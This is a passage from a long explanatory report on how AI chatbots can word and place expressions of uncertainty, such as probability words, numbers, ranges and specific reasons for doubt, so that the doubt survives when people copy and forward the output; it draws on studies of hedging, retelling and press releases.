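A model can avoid hedging a claim by making it less specific, until it is safe to state flatly. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. The second is less informative but much more likely to be right. They suggest judging a model by whether it gives the most useful answer it can support at a required level of confidence.

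Narrowing a claim helps in relayed text because the limit is part of the claim. "The March 2024 terms list water damage as covered" contains no hedge for an intermediary to delete. Suppose this narrower claim is 95% likely to be right but worth only 0.6 if it is, with the other numbers as before. Stated flatly, its expected value is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 4, or 0.37, compared with 0.26 for the hedged broader claim, even if its hedge survives 90% of the time.

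A narrow claim can still be read or repeated as a broad one. A reader may assume that the March 2024 terms still apply, and a model that summarizes the email may drop the date. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, models often dropped the limits on research findings. The narrower claim must also answer the question. If the customer bought her phone last week, terms from 2024 may not help her.

Looking the claim up is usually better than hedging or narrowing it, because a search can resolve the doubt. It is most valuable when an error would have serious consequences and the model can't predict the answer. But Kalai and colleagues argue that search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. Search also doesn't necessarily help with reasoning errors, such as miscounting letters. If a search fails,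 the model should report what it couldn't find rather than fill the gap from memory.

The model can also ask where the text will go. An employee who wants to understand the warranty can see the original answer and ask follow-up questions, but the model needs to be surer of a claim before stating it in an email to a customer. Standard tests give no credit for asking, according to Kalai and colleagues, so models may have learned to ask too rarely.

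In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered an AI's questions about their preferences spent less time reviewing its recommendations. Asking where a text will go might have a similar effect, so it makes sense to ask only when the answer would change what the model writes. Often the request already makes the destination clear, as in "write a reply to this customer". When it doesn't, designers could have the model assume that someone may forward any polished, self-contained text.

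### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both ask for honesty about uncertainty. OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the guidance around five values. One of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The update also dropped much of the detailed guidance on style. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the previous one in philosophy and in practice.

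Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, treats calibration as part of honesty. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge when relevant, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. This standard is more exact than being truthful about uncertainty, because it also rules out hedging claims the model is sure of.

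The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) discusses the risk that a model shares damaging false information about someone, which social media may then amplify. It lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the impact of such errors. That works only if people pass on the uncertainty along with the claim, and people sharing a striking claim online have little reason to do so.

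Other parts of the current Spec could cover relay. Newsroom America reports that minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and that a new subsection covers using context to understand what people intend. Copying is a foreseeable consequence of writing a customer email, so a model could reasonably apply both principles to the final reader. Anthropic's standard concerns what Claude asserts, so it doesn't settle how an answer should read after someone has shortened it.

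## Choosing words or numbers to express confidence

A hedge can mislead the final reader even when it is passed on unchanged, because she may take it to mean a different probability than the one it was chosen to express. Suppose a chatbot estimates a 60% chance that a phone's manufacturer will pay for a repair, and writes that the manufacturer will "likely" pay. An employee forwards the sentence unchanged, and the customer takes "likely" to mean 85%, which makes her far too confident.

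### How people read probability words

In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but the official and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the board members who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, a disagreement they hadn't noticed while working on the text together.

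Kent and a colleague drew up a table of fixed meanings. "Almost certain" stood for about 93%, "probable" for about 75% and "probably not" for about 30%, with margins of 6 to 12 points. Some colleagues, whom Kent called "poets", objected that the definitions gave language a bogus precision, and he gave up on getting the agencies to agree on a strict vocabulary. He admitted the poets were right that many readers would take the words loosely, however carefully the writer had chosen them. The final reader of a passed-on AI output is even less likely to follow a definition, because she may never see it.

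Some words are clearer than others. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other expressions. "Possible" is especially vague. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and models express doubt, cites studies in which people used or understood it to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Its meaning also depends on the topic. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if both are equally common.

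Organizations define probability words differently. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and 60–90% at NATO.

The IPCC, which assesses climate research for governments, prints its definitions of probability words in a table in each report. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a test of whether readers follow these definitions, based on almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each conveyed. One group saw the sentences as printed, along with the table. The other group saw the numerical range beside the word every time, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

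| Term | Estimates that matched the IPCC's range, with the table only | With the range beside the word |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 19% | 37% |

Readers in every sample took the IPCC's probability terms to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing each term's numerical range beside it raised the average share of matching estimates from 27% to 40%. A definition therefore works better beside the term than in a separate table, which an intermediary would probably not copy anyway.

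Even so, about 60% of participants' estimates fell outside the range stated in the sentence. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that one of the researchers thought people's opinions affected how they read the sentences. Budescu also argues that the IPCC's ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are narrower and more extreme than what people ordinarily mean by those words. When his team set new ranges based on how Americans use the terms, about 40% of British and Australian readers' estimates matched them, compared with 26% for the IPCC's ranges. Designers should therefore start from the probability and choose a word that people already use for it, rather than give a familiar word a new definition.

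Readers who see a number may not need a word as well. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested how closely 1,202 people followed a standard scale. People who saw numbers, with or without words, followed it more closely than people who saw only words, and were better at telling low probabilities from high ones. The study's preprint also reports that a word and a number together did no better than the number alone.

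### What a model's "very likely" is worth

Models interpret probability words roughly as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put a number on eleven such expressions. The models ranked them in the same order as people do, but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. When a model writes that side effects are "unlikely", a patient may therefore infer a smaller risk than the model assigns to that word. The human ratings came from much older studies, so part of the gap may reflect changes in how people use the words.

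Knowing what a word means doesn't ensure that a model attaches it to the right claims. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, told GPT-4o to answer science quiz questions and to include phrases from a list of uncertainty expressions. An algorithm then gave each phrase a score between 0 and 1, choosing the scores that best predicted which answers were right. The researchers compared these scores with average human ratings of the same phrases:

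| Phrase | Human rating | Score fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o's "I think" was a better sign of a right answer than its "very likely", whereas people rate "very likely" much higher.

The fitted scores don't show how often answers with each phrase were right, so the score of 0 for "likely" doesn't mean that every such answer was wrong. The algorithm averaged the scores when an answer contained several phrases, and a phrase that appears in few answers can easily get an extreme score. The models are also old, and they were told to hedge, so they may have added hedges they would otherwise have left out. The study is good evidence that human ratings are a poor guide to a model's hedges, but it doesn't show how far a current model's "very likely"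 overstates its accuracy.

If the phrases a product uses to express confidence suggest that its claims are right more often than they are, final readers will be overconfident even when every intermediary copies every word. For example, if the claims that a chatbot calls "very likely" are right 60% of the time, readers who take the phrase to mean 85% will be overconfident by 25 points. To fix this, the designer has to measure how often claims with each phrase are right, then either state that percentage or switch to a phrase that people take to mean it.

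### What numbers add and what they cost

A number that expresses confidence stays intact when someone pastes the sentence containing it, and readers are less likely to misunderstand it than a word. People are more likely to drop or change the number when they retell the claim. Intermediaries in Graeber and colleagues' experiment often left out the confidence figure, although Salmen and colleagues found that numbers changed less than words along a chain of retellings.

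Intermediaries may also replace a number with a word. Ulmer and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to prefer receiving probabilities as numbers but giving them in words, so an intermediary may be glad to read "70%" and still write "probably" to the customer. She may also benefit from being vague. In two experiments reported in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024) found that people put numerical estimates into words to persuade others. An employee who favors a supplier could turn a 55% chance of on-time delivery into "they'll probably deliver on time" without saying anything false.

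A model may make the same substitution when it rewrites a text. Petridis and colleagues gave models a probability, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. On average, GPT-5.5's number differed from the original probability by 4.5 percentage points, Claude Haiku 4.5's by 15, and GPT-5.4 nano's by nearly 27, slightly worse than if it had answered 50% every time. A probability could therefore change a lot if one small model puts it into words and another turns it back into a number.

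Numbers can also suggest more precision than the evidence supports. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat round figures as approximate, while a figure such as 52% implies an exact calculation. They add that users may give a model's percentage more authority than it deserves, because the model has no access to the true likelihood. Passing the number on probably makes this worse, since a customer who reads "a 73% chance" in an email from a shop may assume that it comes from the shop's records. Rounding to "about 70%" and saying where the figure comes from both help.

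Numbers don't always make the sender more credible. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that numbers made forecasters more credible when their low-probability forecasts were inaccurate, but less credible when those forecasts were accurate. Numbers made no difference to credibility for high-probability forecasts. Words also conveyed implied recommendations more clearly than numbers did. For example, "the part is unlikely to arrive by Friday" suggests that the customer should make other plans, while "there is a 20% chance that the part will arrive by Friday" is clearer about the odds but may not prompt her to act.

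### Ranges and trust

Employees may worry that giving a range will make readers trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read short texts about topics such as unemployment or migration. Some saw only one figure, such as 101,000 migrants. Others also saw a range (68,000 to 132,000) or a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower.

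Across the four online experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, and the verbal statement by 0.55. Trust in the source fell by only 0.03 with the range and by 0.21 with the statement. In the fifth experiment, on the BBC News website, readers found an unemployment rate of "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" slightly more uncertain than 3.9% alone, but trusted it about as much. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, write that a growing body of research has found similar results.

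The verbal statement may have reduced trust more than the range partly because it conveyed more doubt. It made figures seem about twice as uncertain as the range did. In one experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the figure seemed. Readers may therefore need help judging whether a range is wide, for example "between $180 and $240, which is a wide range for this repair". The words "estimated" and "around" did not noticeably increase perceived uncertainty on their own, so designers shouldn't rely on them as hedges.

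These experiments concerned the size of a quantity, such as a repair bill, rather than the chance that a claim is true. They are more direct evidence for writing "the repair will cost between $180 and $240" than for writing "there is a 60–80% chance that the manufacturer will pay".

### One claim in five forms

A chatbot could express doubt about whether the manufacturer will pay for the repair in any of these ways:

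| Form | Example | What it tells the final reader | What relay may do to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hedge | The manufacturer will probably pay for the repair. | Payment is more likely than not, by an unclear margin | Delete "probably" or replace it with a stronger word |
| Word with number | The manufacturer will probably (about 70%) pay for the repair. | The approximate odds, but not what they rest on | Keep the word and drop the number |
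| Numerical range | There is a 60–80% chance that the manufacturer will pay for the repair. | The odds, and how rough they are | Reduce the range to "70%" or "probably" |
| Frequency | The manufacturer paid for 14 of the last 20 repairs like this one. | How similar cases turned out | Turn the count into "usually pays" |
| Reason for doubt | The manufacturer may refuse to pay for the repair because the phone's seal is cracked. | What could go wrong, but not how likely it is | Drop the reason, or turn "may refuse" into "will refuse" |

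The evidence is strongest for bare hedges. Many studies show that people interpret the same hedge differently, and the experiments on retelling and rewriting show how easily hedges change or disappear. There is good evidence that pairing a word with a number improves understanding, but it is only an inference that intermediaries would drop the number first. It is also an inference that they would reduce a range to its midpoint, although people do tend to round numbers.

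The case for frequencies rests on inference. "14 of the last 20" contains no hedge for an intermediary to delete, and it remains true whatever happens to this customer's claim. The customer can also ask whether those repairs were like hers. Frequencies require actual records, though, and a model that restates its own 70% estimate as "7 out of 10 customers" has invented a track record.

The argument for giving a reason is also an inference, since no one has tested whether people retelling a message keep a specific detail, such as a cracked seal, more often than they keep "probably". A reason also gives the customer something she can act on, such as having the seal inspected.

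A product can also give a number and name the main risk: "There is about a 70% chance that the manufacturer will pay for the repair. The main risk is the cracked seal." Someone who passes this on without the number may still mention the seal. However, the answer is longer, which gives people more reason to shorten it.

### Whether models should hedge like people

Ulmer and colleagues argue for "anthropomimetic uncertainty", meaning that models should express doubt somewhat as people do. They want a model to use the same expressions for similar levels of confidence, adapt them to the user and explain why it is unsure. Their aim is for models' hedges to work as listeners expect, not to make models seem more human, because they expect people to treat chatbots as conversation partners in any case. They also see an advantage in vague words when a model has only a rough sense of how likely something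 is, because "probably" conveys that roughness better than "68%".

They show that models fall short of this consistency. They put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in different role-plays. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in only one way (words or numbers) or not at all. When the models played a citizen addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed it, often in both ways. How well their confidence matched their accuracy also varied greatly between role-plays. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, but developers of any product that assigns its chatbot a role could check for the same problem.

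Ordinary hedges such as "I think" and "maybe" are generic, so they are probably the easiest to lose when someone passes on an AI's output. People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. Ulmer and colleagues note that they hedge more when talking to someone of higher status, and that they hedge to avoid blame if they turn out to be wrong. If a model imitated these habits, its hedges wouldn't reflect its accuracy, and a final reader who never saw the conversation couldn't tell politeness from doubt.

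Adapting hedges to the user has a similar problem, because someone else may end up relying on the answer. A repair technician may know what a chatbot means by "should be fine", while his customer doesn't. The other two proposals work much better when answers are passed on. A final reader can learn what a word means only if the model uses it consistently, and an explanation gives the user something specific to pass on. It therefore makes sense for a model to hedge conversationally with its user, but to use more explicit wording in text that the user is likely to forward.

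### Wording for different settings

No study has compared these forms in real emails, reports or legal documents, so the following advice is mostly inference.

When an AI drafts a casual email for an employee to send to a customer, it should state what is known and give one specific reason for doubt, as in "The warranty covers this fault, but the manufacturer may refuse to pay because the seal is cracked." A percentage can seem out of place in a friendly message, and the employee may well replace it with a word. The AI should include one if the customer has to weigh the odds, for example when deciding whether to pay for an inspection. It should avoid "I'm not sure", because the employee would sound unsure after pasting it.

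A management report should give ranges for quantities such as costs and dates, and put a rounded number beside each important probability word. It should cite records where they exist, as in "Delivery by June is likely (about 70%), since 14 of the last 20 orders arrived on time." Someone will probably condense the report, so the number and its basis should appear in the main finding as well as in the body. If the number is only the model's estimate and nobody has checked its calibration, the report should say so or use a word instead.

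A technical document should use the field's own scale if it has one, name it, and print the range every time a term appears. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that the research literature consistently criticizes using probability words alone. A glossary isn't enough, because an excerpt may not include it, and *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) reports that even readers who have such guidelines often ignore them. Naming the scale also prevents a reader who knows NATO's "likely" from applying it to an EFSA assessment.

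A legal document should state exactly what remains unchecked, as in "The 2019 contract allows termination for late payment. Nobody has checked whether the 2023 amendment changed this." This gives a lawyer a specific task, unlike "the contract probably allows termination." Some unverified claims shouldn't be included even with a hedge. If a chatbot's confidence that a precedent exists is 80%, someone should look it up before it goes into a court filing, and leave it out if they can't find it.

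## Placing the doubt so that it is copied with the claim

The final reader sees the doubt expressed in a chatbot's answer only if the intermediary copies it. Intermediaries often copy only part of an answer, so designers have to decide where to put the doubt as well as how to word it.

### What copying keeps

When someone copies part of a web page, the browser puts the selection on the clipboard, the computer's temporary store for copied material, which can hold it in several formats. Under an older draft standard from W3C (2016), which sets web standards, browsers should store both a formatted and a plain-text version. Under the current draft, W3C's *Clipboard API and events* (2026), pasting inserts the most suitable format that the destination supports. A word processor usually takes the formatted version, including bold type and links, while a text message takes only the characters.

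These rules limit which signs of doubt can reach the final reader. Programs differ, so the table gives the usual result:

| Signal on the screen | Pasted with formatting | Pasted as plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Words inside the copied sentence | Kept | Kept |
| Colored highlighting or bold type | Often kept, but without the key that explains it | Lost |
| Tooltip (a note that appears when the pointer rests on a word) | Usually lost | Lost |
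| Footer, such as "AI can make mistakes" | Lost unless selected | Lost unless selected |
| Chatbot's remarks before or after a draft | Lost unless selected | Lost unless selected |
| Provenance metadata (a hidden record of where a text came from) | Usually lost | Lost |

Highlighting can mislead the final reader even when it survives. A chatbot might use red for doubtful words, but a customer who sees a date in red may think the sender wanted to stress it. Bold type can also fail, because chatbots often produce it with Markdown, which marks bold words with asterisks, and some programs display the asterisks instead. *Contextuality and Contradictions* (2026) lists leftover Markdown among the signs people use to identify AI writing. People passing the text on therefore have a reason to tidy up the emphasized words, and may delete a hedge in the process.

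Chatbots often put doubts in a remark outside the draft, such as "Here's your email. You may want to check the delivery date first." This helps the intermediary, who can then check the date. But a button that copies only the draft omits the remark, so the doubt also needs to be in the draft.

Provenance metadata might record which program generated a text and when. This metadata is usually attached to a file, so someone who copies a paragraph out of the file leaves the metadata behind. A browser can add metadata to the clipboard, but the receiving program would have to read it, keep it and display it. Even then, the final reader would learn only that an AI wrote the paragraph, not which sentences to doubt.

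The W3C draft also lets a web page replace the selected text when the user copies it. A chatbot could use this to convert on-screen signals of doubt into words, so that a highlighted "June 19" arrives in the email as "June 19 (not confirmed)". However, users might resent receiving words they didn't select, and could delete them once they noticed.

### Doubts that stay in the interface

U-Lens, a system for checking long AI answers, shows how much useful information about doubt can exist only on the screen. It highlights doubtful passages, ranks them in a side panel and opens a card for each one that explains what might be wrong and how to check it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the system with 18 people, who imagined they were preparing background material for a group assignment. They had to check an AI's answer before passing it to a teammate, but could make only five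 checks. Each person did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler display that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high.

With U-Lens, participants finished in about 22 minutes instead of 29. They also wasted fewer of their five checks on statements without errors (0.13 on average, compared with 1.75). They were not significantly more accurate at judging whether statements were correct. At the end, they wrote a note for the teammate about what they had checked and what remained uncertain. Two researchers rated these notes out of 5, and the average was 3.6 with U-Lens and 2.8 with the simpler display.

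Participants described the doubts in notes that a teammate could read, but they did so because the task required it, and Mei and colleagues didn't test what a teammate would have believed after reading them. An office worker who pasted the same answer into an email would probably leave out all the explanations in the cards. A product with a display like this could draft the note for the user, or write each unresolved doubt into the sentence it concerns.

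A note may also make the rest of the answer look safer than it is. One participant said that if U-Lens failed to mark a sentence that contained an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". A teammate who reads a list of open questions could likewise assume that someone has checked everything else.

### Evidence from press releases

Press releases are the best-studied kind of text written for others to relay. Universities and journals use them to announce new research, and journalists, often short of time, reuse much of the content. Researchers can therefore compare the original paper, the press release and the news story.

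In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) checked 462 press releases and 668 news stories for statements that went further than the original paper, which they counted as exaggerated. The press releases were issued by 20 leading UK universities in 2011. For example, a paper might report that people who drink more wine have higher cancer rates, while the press release states that wine increases the risk of cancer.

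| Type of exaggeration | News stories with it when the release had it | News stories with it when the release didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | 58% | 17% |
| Causal claim based on a correlation | 81% | 18% |
| Claim about humans based on animal or other non-human research | 86% | 10% |

Journalists therefore seem to have repeated exaggerations much more often than they introduced them. The study can't prove this, because some papers may invite exaggeration from both press officers and journalists. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. They found similar gaps for causal claims (82% versus 16%) and for claims about humans (72% versus 9%), but no such gap for advice.

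Doubts carry over too, though less reliably. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News*, added press releases from leading journals, bringing the total to 996. When a press release included a caveat (a statement about the limits of a finding) about a causal claim, 46% of the resulting news stories included one as well, compared with 10% when it didn't.

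Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, then ran a randomized trial with nine UK press offices. Before the offices issued 312 press releases, the researchers randomly assigned each release to one of four groups:

- They suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, for example by writing that wine "may increase cancer risk" if the study had found only a correlation.
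- They suggested adding a separate sentence on whether this kind of study can establish cause and effect.
- They made both suggestions.
- They suggested an unimportant change of wording, as a control.

The press offices were free to refuse. The researchers then examined 2,257 news stories based on the releases.

The random assignment made little difference. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the researchers had suggested matching claims and 52% when they hadn't. The differences for main claims and separate statements were not significant. One reason is that most press releases in the comparison groups already made claims that matched the evidence, so the suggestions changed few of them.

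The researchers also compared news stories by what the published press releases contained, regardless of which group each release had been assigned to. This comparison is not randomized, so other differences between the releases may explain part of the result.

| In the news | When the release had it | When the release didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 67% | 39% |
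| Statement about cause and effect | 20% | Under 1% |

This is the closest available test of whether doubt survives better inside a claim or in a separate sentence. The gap between 67% and 20% exaggerates the advantage of putting doubt inside the claim, because many journalists matched their claims to the evidence regardless of the press release's wording. Well-matched wording in the press release was associated with an increase of 28 percentage points, and a separate statement with an increase of about 20 points.

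The headlines give clearer evidence. When a press release had neither a well-matched claim nor a separate statement, 31% of news headlines matched the evidence. The figure was 33% with only a separate statement and 65% with only a well-matched claim. A doubt further down the page therefore had almost no effect on the line that people are most likely to read and share.

Separate caveats still affect people who see them. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019), in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest*, gave 164 people short science stories. Some stories ended with a general caveat that more research was needed, and others with the same caveat plus a specific reason. One group rated how confident the researchers seemed, from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered this rating by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. The other group rated how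 interesting the stories were, and neither caveat affected their ratings.

In a later experiment, even an irrelevant sentence lowered readers' ratings of the researchers' confidence by about 6 points if it began with a phrase like "One caveat to the findings". Readers therefore respond partly to being told that there is a limitation and partly to what it is. Bott and colleagues collected the ratings right after people had read a story, and didn't test whether people would remember the caveat or pass it on.

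Journalists are an imperfect stand-in for office workers. They choose which press releases to cover, look for a strong story, and often don't write their own headlines. An office worker has usually asked for the answer and may paste a sentence unchanged, so a hedge inside it could survive more often than it does in the news. But journalists also have training and editors to remind them of caveats, and the employee in the warranty example has neither. The percentages are therefore unreliable for predicting what happens in office email, but the difference between doubt inside a claim and doubt outside it probably applies there too.

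### Six rules for placing doubt

These results and the earlier evidence on retelling and rewriting suggest six rules. No one has tested any of them by following an AI's answer to a final reader.

| Rule | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Put the doubt in the same clause as the claim | Partly tested, on journalists |
| Make the doubt part of the grammar | Inferred |
| Give the specific reason for the doubt | Tested on direct readers, inferred for relay |
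| Use a voice that the intermediary can send | Inferred |
| Mark well-supported claims too | Partly tested, on journalists |
| Hedge only where it matters | Inferred |

The first rule follows from how people select text, since they often stop at the end of a sentence. Professional writers don't necessarily follow it. Samuel, Williams and Gardner (2015), in *UK science press officers, professional vision and the generation of expectations*, found that press officers cared whether a caveat was present, but not necessarily where it was. Journalists, however, have repeatedly pointed out that people are unlikely to read a whole article. Putting the doubt in the same clause as the claim doesn't guarantee that it will be copied either, because a word like "may" is easy to delete. In the trial by Adams and colleagues, about a third of news stories made a strong causal claim about a correlational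 study even though the press release had been cautious.

The second rule makes that deletion harder. Designers can test a sentence by removing the words of doubt and seeing whether a complete sentence remains. "The warranty probably covers water damage" is still complete without "probably". Cutting "decides after an inspection whether" from "The manufacturer decides after an inspection whether the warranty covers water damage" leaves an ungrammatical sentence. An intermediary could still copy only the last five words or rewrite the whole sentence, but is less likely to do so by accident.

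A doubt in a clause that begins with "although" is easily separated from the claim. Cutting the first half of "Although the seal is cracked, the manufacturer should pay" removes the reason for doubt. Bott and colleagues didn't test such sentences, but they suggest that readers may also think less about a limitation presented as background. It is safer to put the doubt in the main clause, as in "The cracked seal may lead the manufacturer to refuse payment."

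A specific reason gives readers more cause for caution than a general caveat, although the specific caveats in the experiment were also longer. Specific reasons may also be more likely to survive being passed on, but this is still an inference from how easily people confuse one generic hedge with another. *Lost Before Translation* provides some indirect support. When models repeatedly rewrote text, the names of places and organizations outlasted hedges, so a doubt that names the supplier or the manufacturer may last longer than "probably".

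The fourth rule is about who seems to be speaking, so it excludes more than "I'm not sure". "We haven't confirmed this" sounds better in a company's email, but it may be false, because the model doesn't know what her colleagues have confirmed. "I checked the current terms" is worse, because she would be claiming to have made a check she never made. It is safest to use a sentence that is true no matter who sends it, such as "The March 2024 terms list water damage as covered."

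Well-supported claims need to be marked as such because they become less credible when retold. In their 2016 study, Sumner and colleagues also looked for justifications, meaning reasons given for a conclusion. When a press release justified a claim about a relationship, 48% of news stories did too, compared with 4% when it didn't. But the support has to be real. Justifications for advice were more common when the advice was exaggerated, so an answer that explains itself isn't necessarily more careful.

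The last rule, which limits the others, is that a draft should express doubt only about claims that could change what the reader does, such as a delivery date she will plan around. It can leave out minor doubtful details altogether. Sumner and colleagues warn that journalists might ignore caveats much more often if caveats became common. Readers might likewise ignore an AI tool's caveats if it attached a reason for doubt to every sentence.

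### Three rewritten drafts

The following drafts are invented. The first sentence of each is in bold to show what the final reader gets if the intermediary copies only that sentence.

In the first example, an employee asks a chatbot for an email telling a client when her new office chairs will arrive. The chatbot has the client's order and a message from the supplier with an expected date. It might write:

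> **Your chairs will arrive on Friday, June 19.** The price includes assembly and removal of the packaging. I can't see live tracking, so the date may change.

The first sentence contains no doubt, and the last one makes no sense coming from the employee. A better draft would be:

> **The supplier expects to deliver your chairs on Friday, June 19, but will confirm the date only when the chairs ship.** Your signed order includes assembly and removal of the packaging. Please keep your old chairs until we send you the confirmed date.

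If the employee also cuts everything after "June 19", the client still reads that the supplier "expects" to deliver, because deleting that verb would break the sentence. The second sentence mentions the signed order, so she knows that this part is firm. The third includes something she can do about the doubt.

The second example is a paragraph for a report on new scheduling software. Two of a company's eleven branches tried it for six weeks in spring, and one manager mentioned that swapping shifts had become easier.

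> **The new scheduling software reduces overtime by 18%.** Staff also find it easier to swap shifts. These findings are tentative because they rest on limited data.

The stock warning at the end doesn't tell the reader what is wrong with the data. The rewritten paragraph does:

> **Overtime fell by 18% in the two branches that tried the new scheduling software this spring, but it usually falls in spring.** Payroll records confirm the drop. Comparing these branches with the other nine would show how much of it came from the software.

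This version separates a firm claim (overtime fell) from a doubtful one (the software caused it). It leaves out the remark about swapping shifts, which rested on one person's comment. Its weak point is that the limit to two branches could be lost, since models often drop such limits when they summarize. Even then, "overtime fell by 18%" claims less than "the software reduces overtime".

In the third example, a model writes an executive summary about replacing a supplier that charges $400 per user per year. The new supplier, Northline, offers a fixed price of $480,000 for three years. The company has 600 users and may shrink.

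> **We recommend the three-year Northline contract, which will save $240,000.** Northline meets all our security requirements. Projected savings depend on the assumptions in Appendix B.

Someone who reads only the summary won't see Appendix B, so the assumption that matters has to move into the first sentence:

> **If we keep all 600 users, the three-year Northline contract will save $240,000, but if we fall to 400, it will save nothing.** The security team's May audit found that Northline meets all our requirements. We recommend signing if HR expects to keep at least 500 users.

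The current supplier would charge $720,000 for 600 users over three years and $480,000 for 400, which gives the two results. The condition comes first so that someone who stops copying halfway through the sentence still includes it. An editor can still cut it, because "the contract will save $240,000" is complete without it. A condition is easier to remove than a verb like "expects", so the recommendation repeats the point in a different form.

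### Reminders when copying, and labels on drafts

A web page can detect copying, so a product can also show a reminder at that moment. In the retelling experiment, an on-screen reminder greatly increased how often people mentioned reliability. But those people were also earning a bonus for conveying it, and they recorded only two messages. Someone who copies text dozens of times a day would probably learn to dismiss a reminder that is always the same.

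A more useful reminder would appear only when the selection leaves out an important doubt, and would include the missing words. If the employee copied only the delivery date from a longer answer, the reminder might read, "Your selection leaves out that the supplier hasn't confirmed this date. Add it?" One click would add the sentence. The product could offer to add the support for a firm claim in the same way. This proposal is untested, and it wouldn't reach people who retype an answer, take a screenshot or repeat it aloud.

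Another option is to label the draft "not yet checked". The nearest evidence comes from the software company Atlassian, which asked 903 office workers to review a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It didn't explain how employees would find the new self-help site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by fewer requests. One group saw a rough version, another saw a version polished by AI, and a third saw the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

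Reviewers who saw the unlabeled polished version were 22% less likely to flag the first flaw and 15% less likely to flag the second than those who saw the rough version. Atlassian reports that the label almost entirely removed this effect. The label also reduced the share of reviewers who thought the proposal was close to final from 37% to 21%.

This is weak evidence for a "not yet checked" label. The company's account doesn't include how often the third group found each flaw, and the request for feedback may have mattered more than the label. The reviewers also knew they were supposed to evaluate the proposal, whereas a client reading an email isn't looking for mistakes. Finally, "early draft" means the work is unfinished, not that nobody has checked the facts.

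Like any disclaimer, a label on a whole draft also doesn't identify the doubtful claim. The employee will probably delete it before writing to a client, whether or not she has checked anything. A gap in the text may work better, as in "Your chairs will arrive on [confirm date with supplier]." She has to fill the gap before the sentence is fit to send. If she overlooks it, the client sees that the date is missing instead of relying on a wrong one. Gaps suit facts that the employee can easily look up, but a draft full of them would be little help to her.

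### Whether people will edit the doubt out

People may find these sentences clumsy and edit them before sending. The trial by Adams and colleagues gives some idea of how often, because press officers could accept or reject each suggestion. They accepted 60% of the suggested changes to main claims and 59% of the suggested statements about cause and effect, but only 41% of the changes to headlines, a rough figure because only 22 press releases had a headline to change. The press officers had agreed to take part in a study of careful wording, yet they rejected a large share of the suggestions.

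The fear that caution drives readers away has less support. In the same trial, 55% of press releases received news coverage whether or not the researchers had suggested matching the claims to the evidence. Bott and colleagues had 29 journalism students choose stories in a mock newsroom, and neither caveats nor words like "may" affected which press releases they considered newsworthy. However, Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to be covered.

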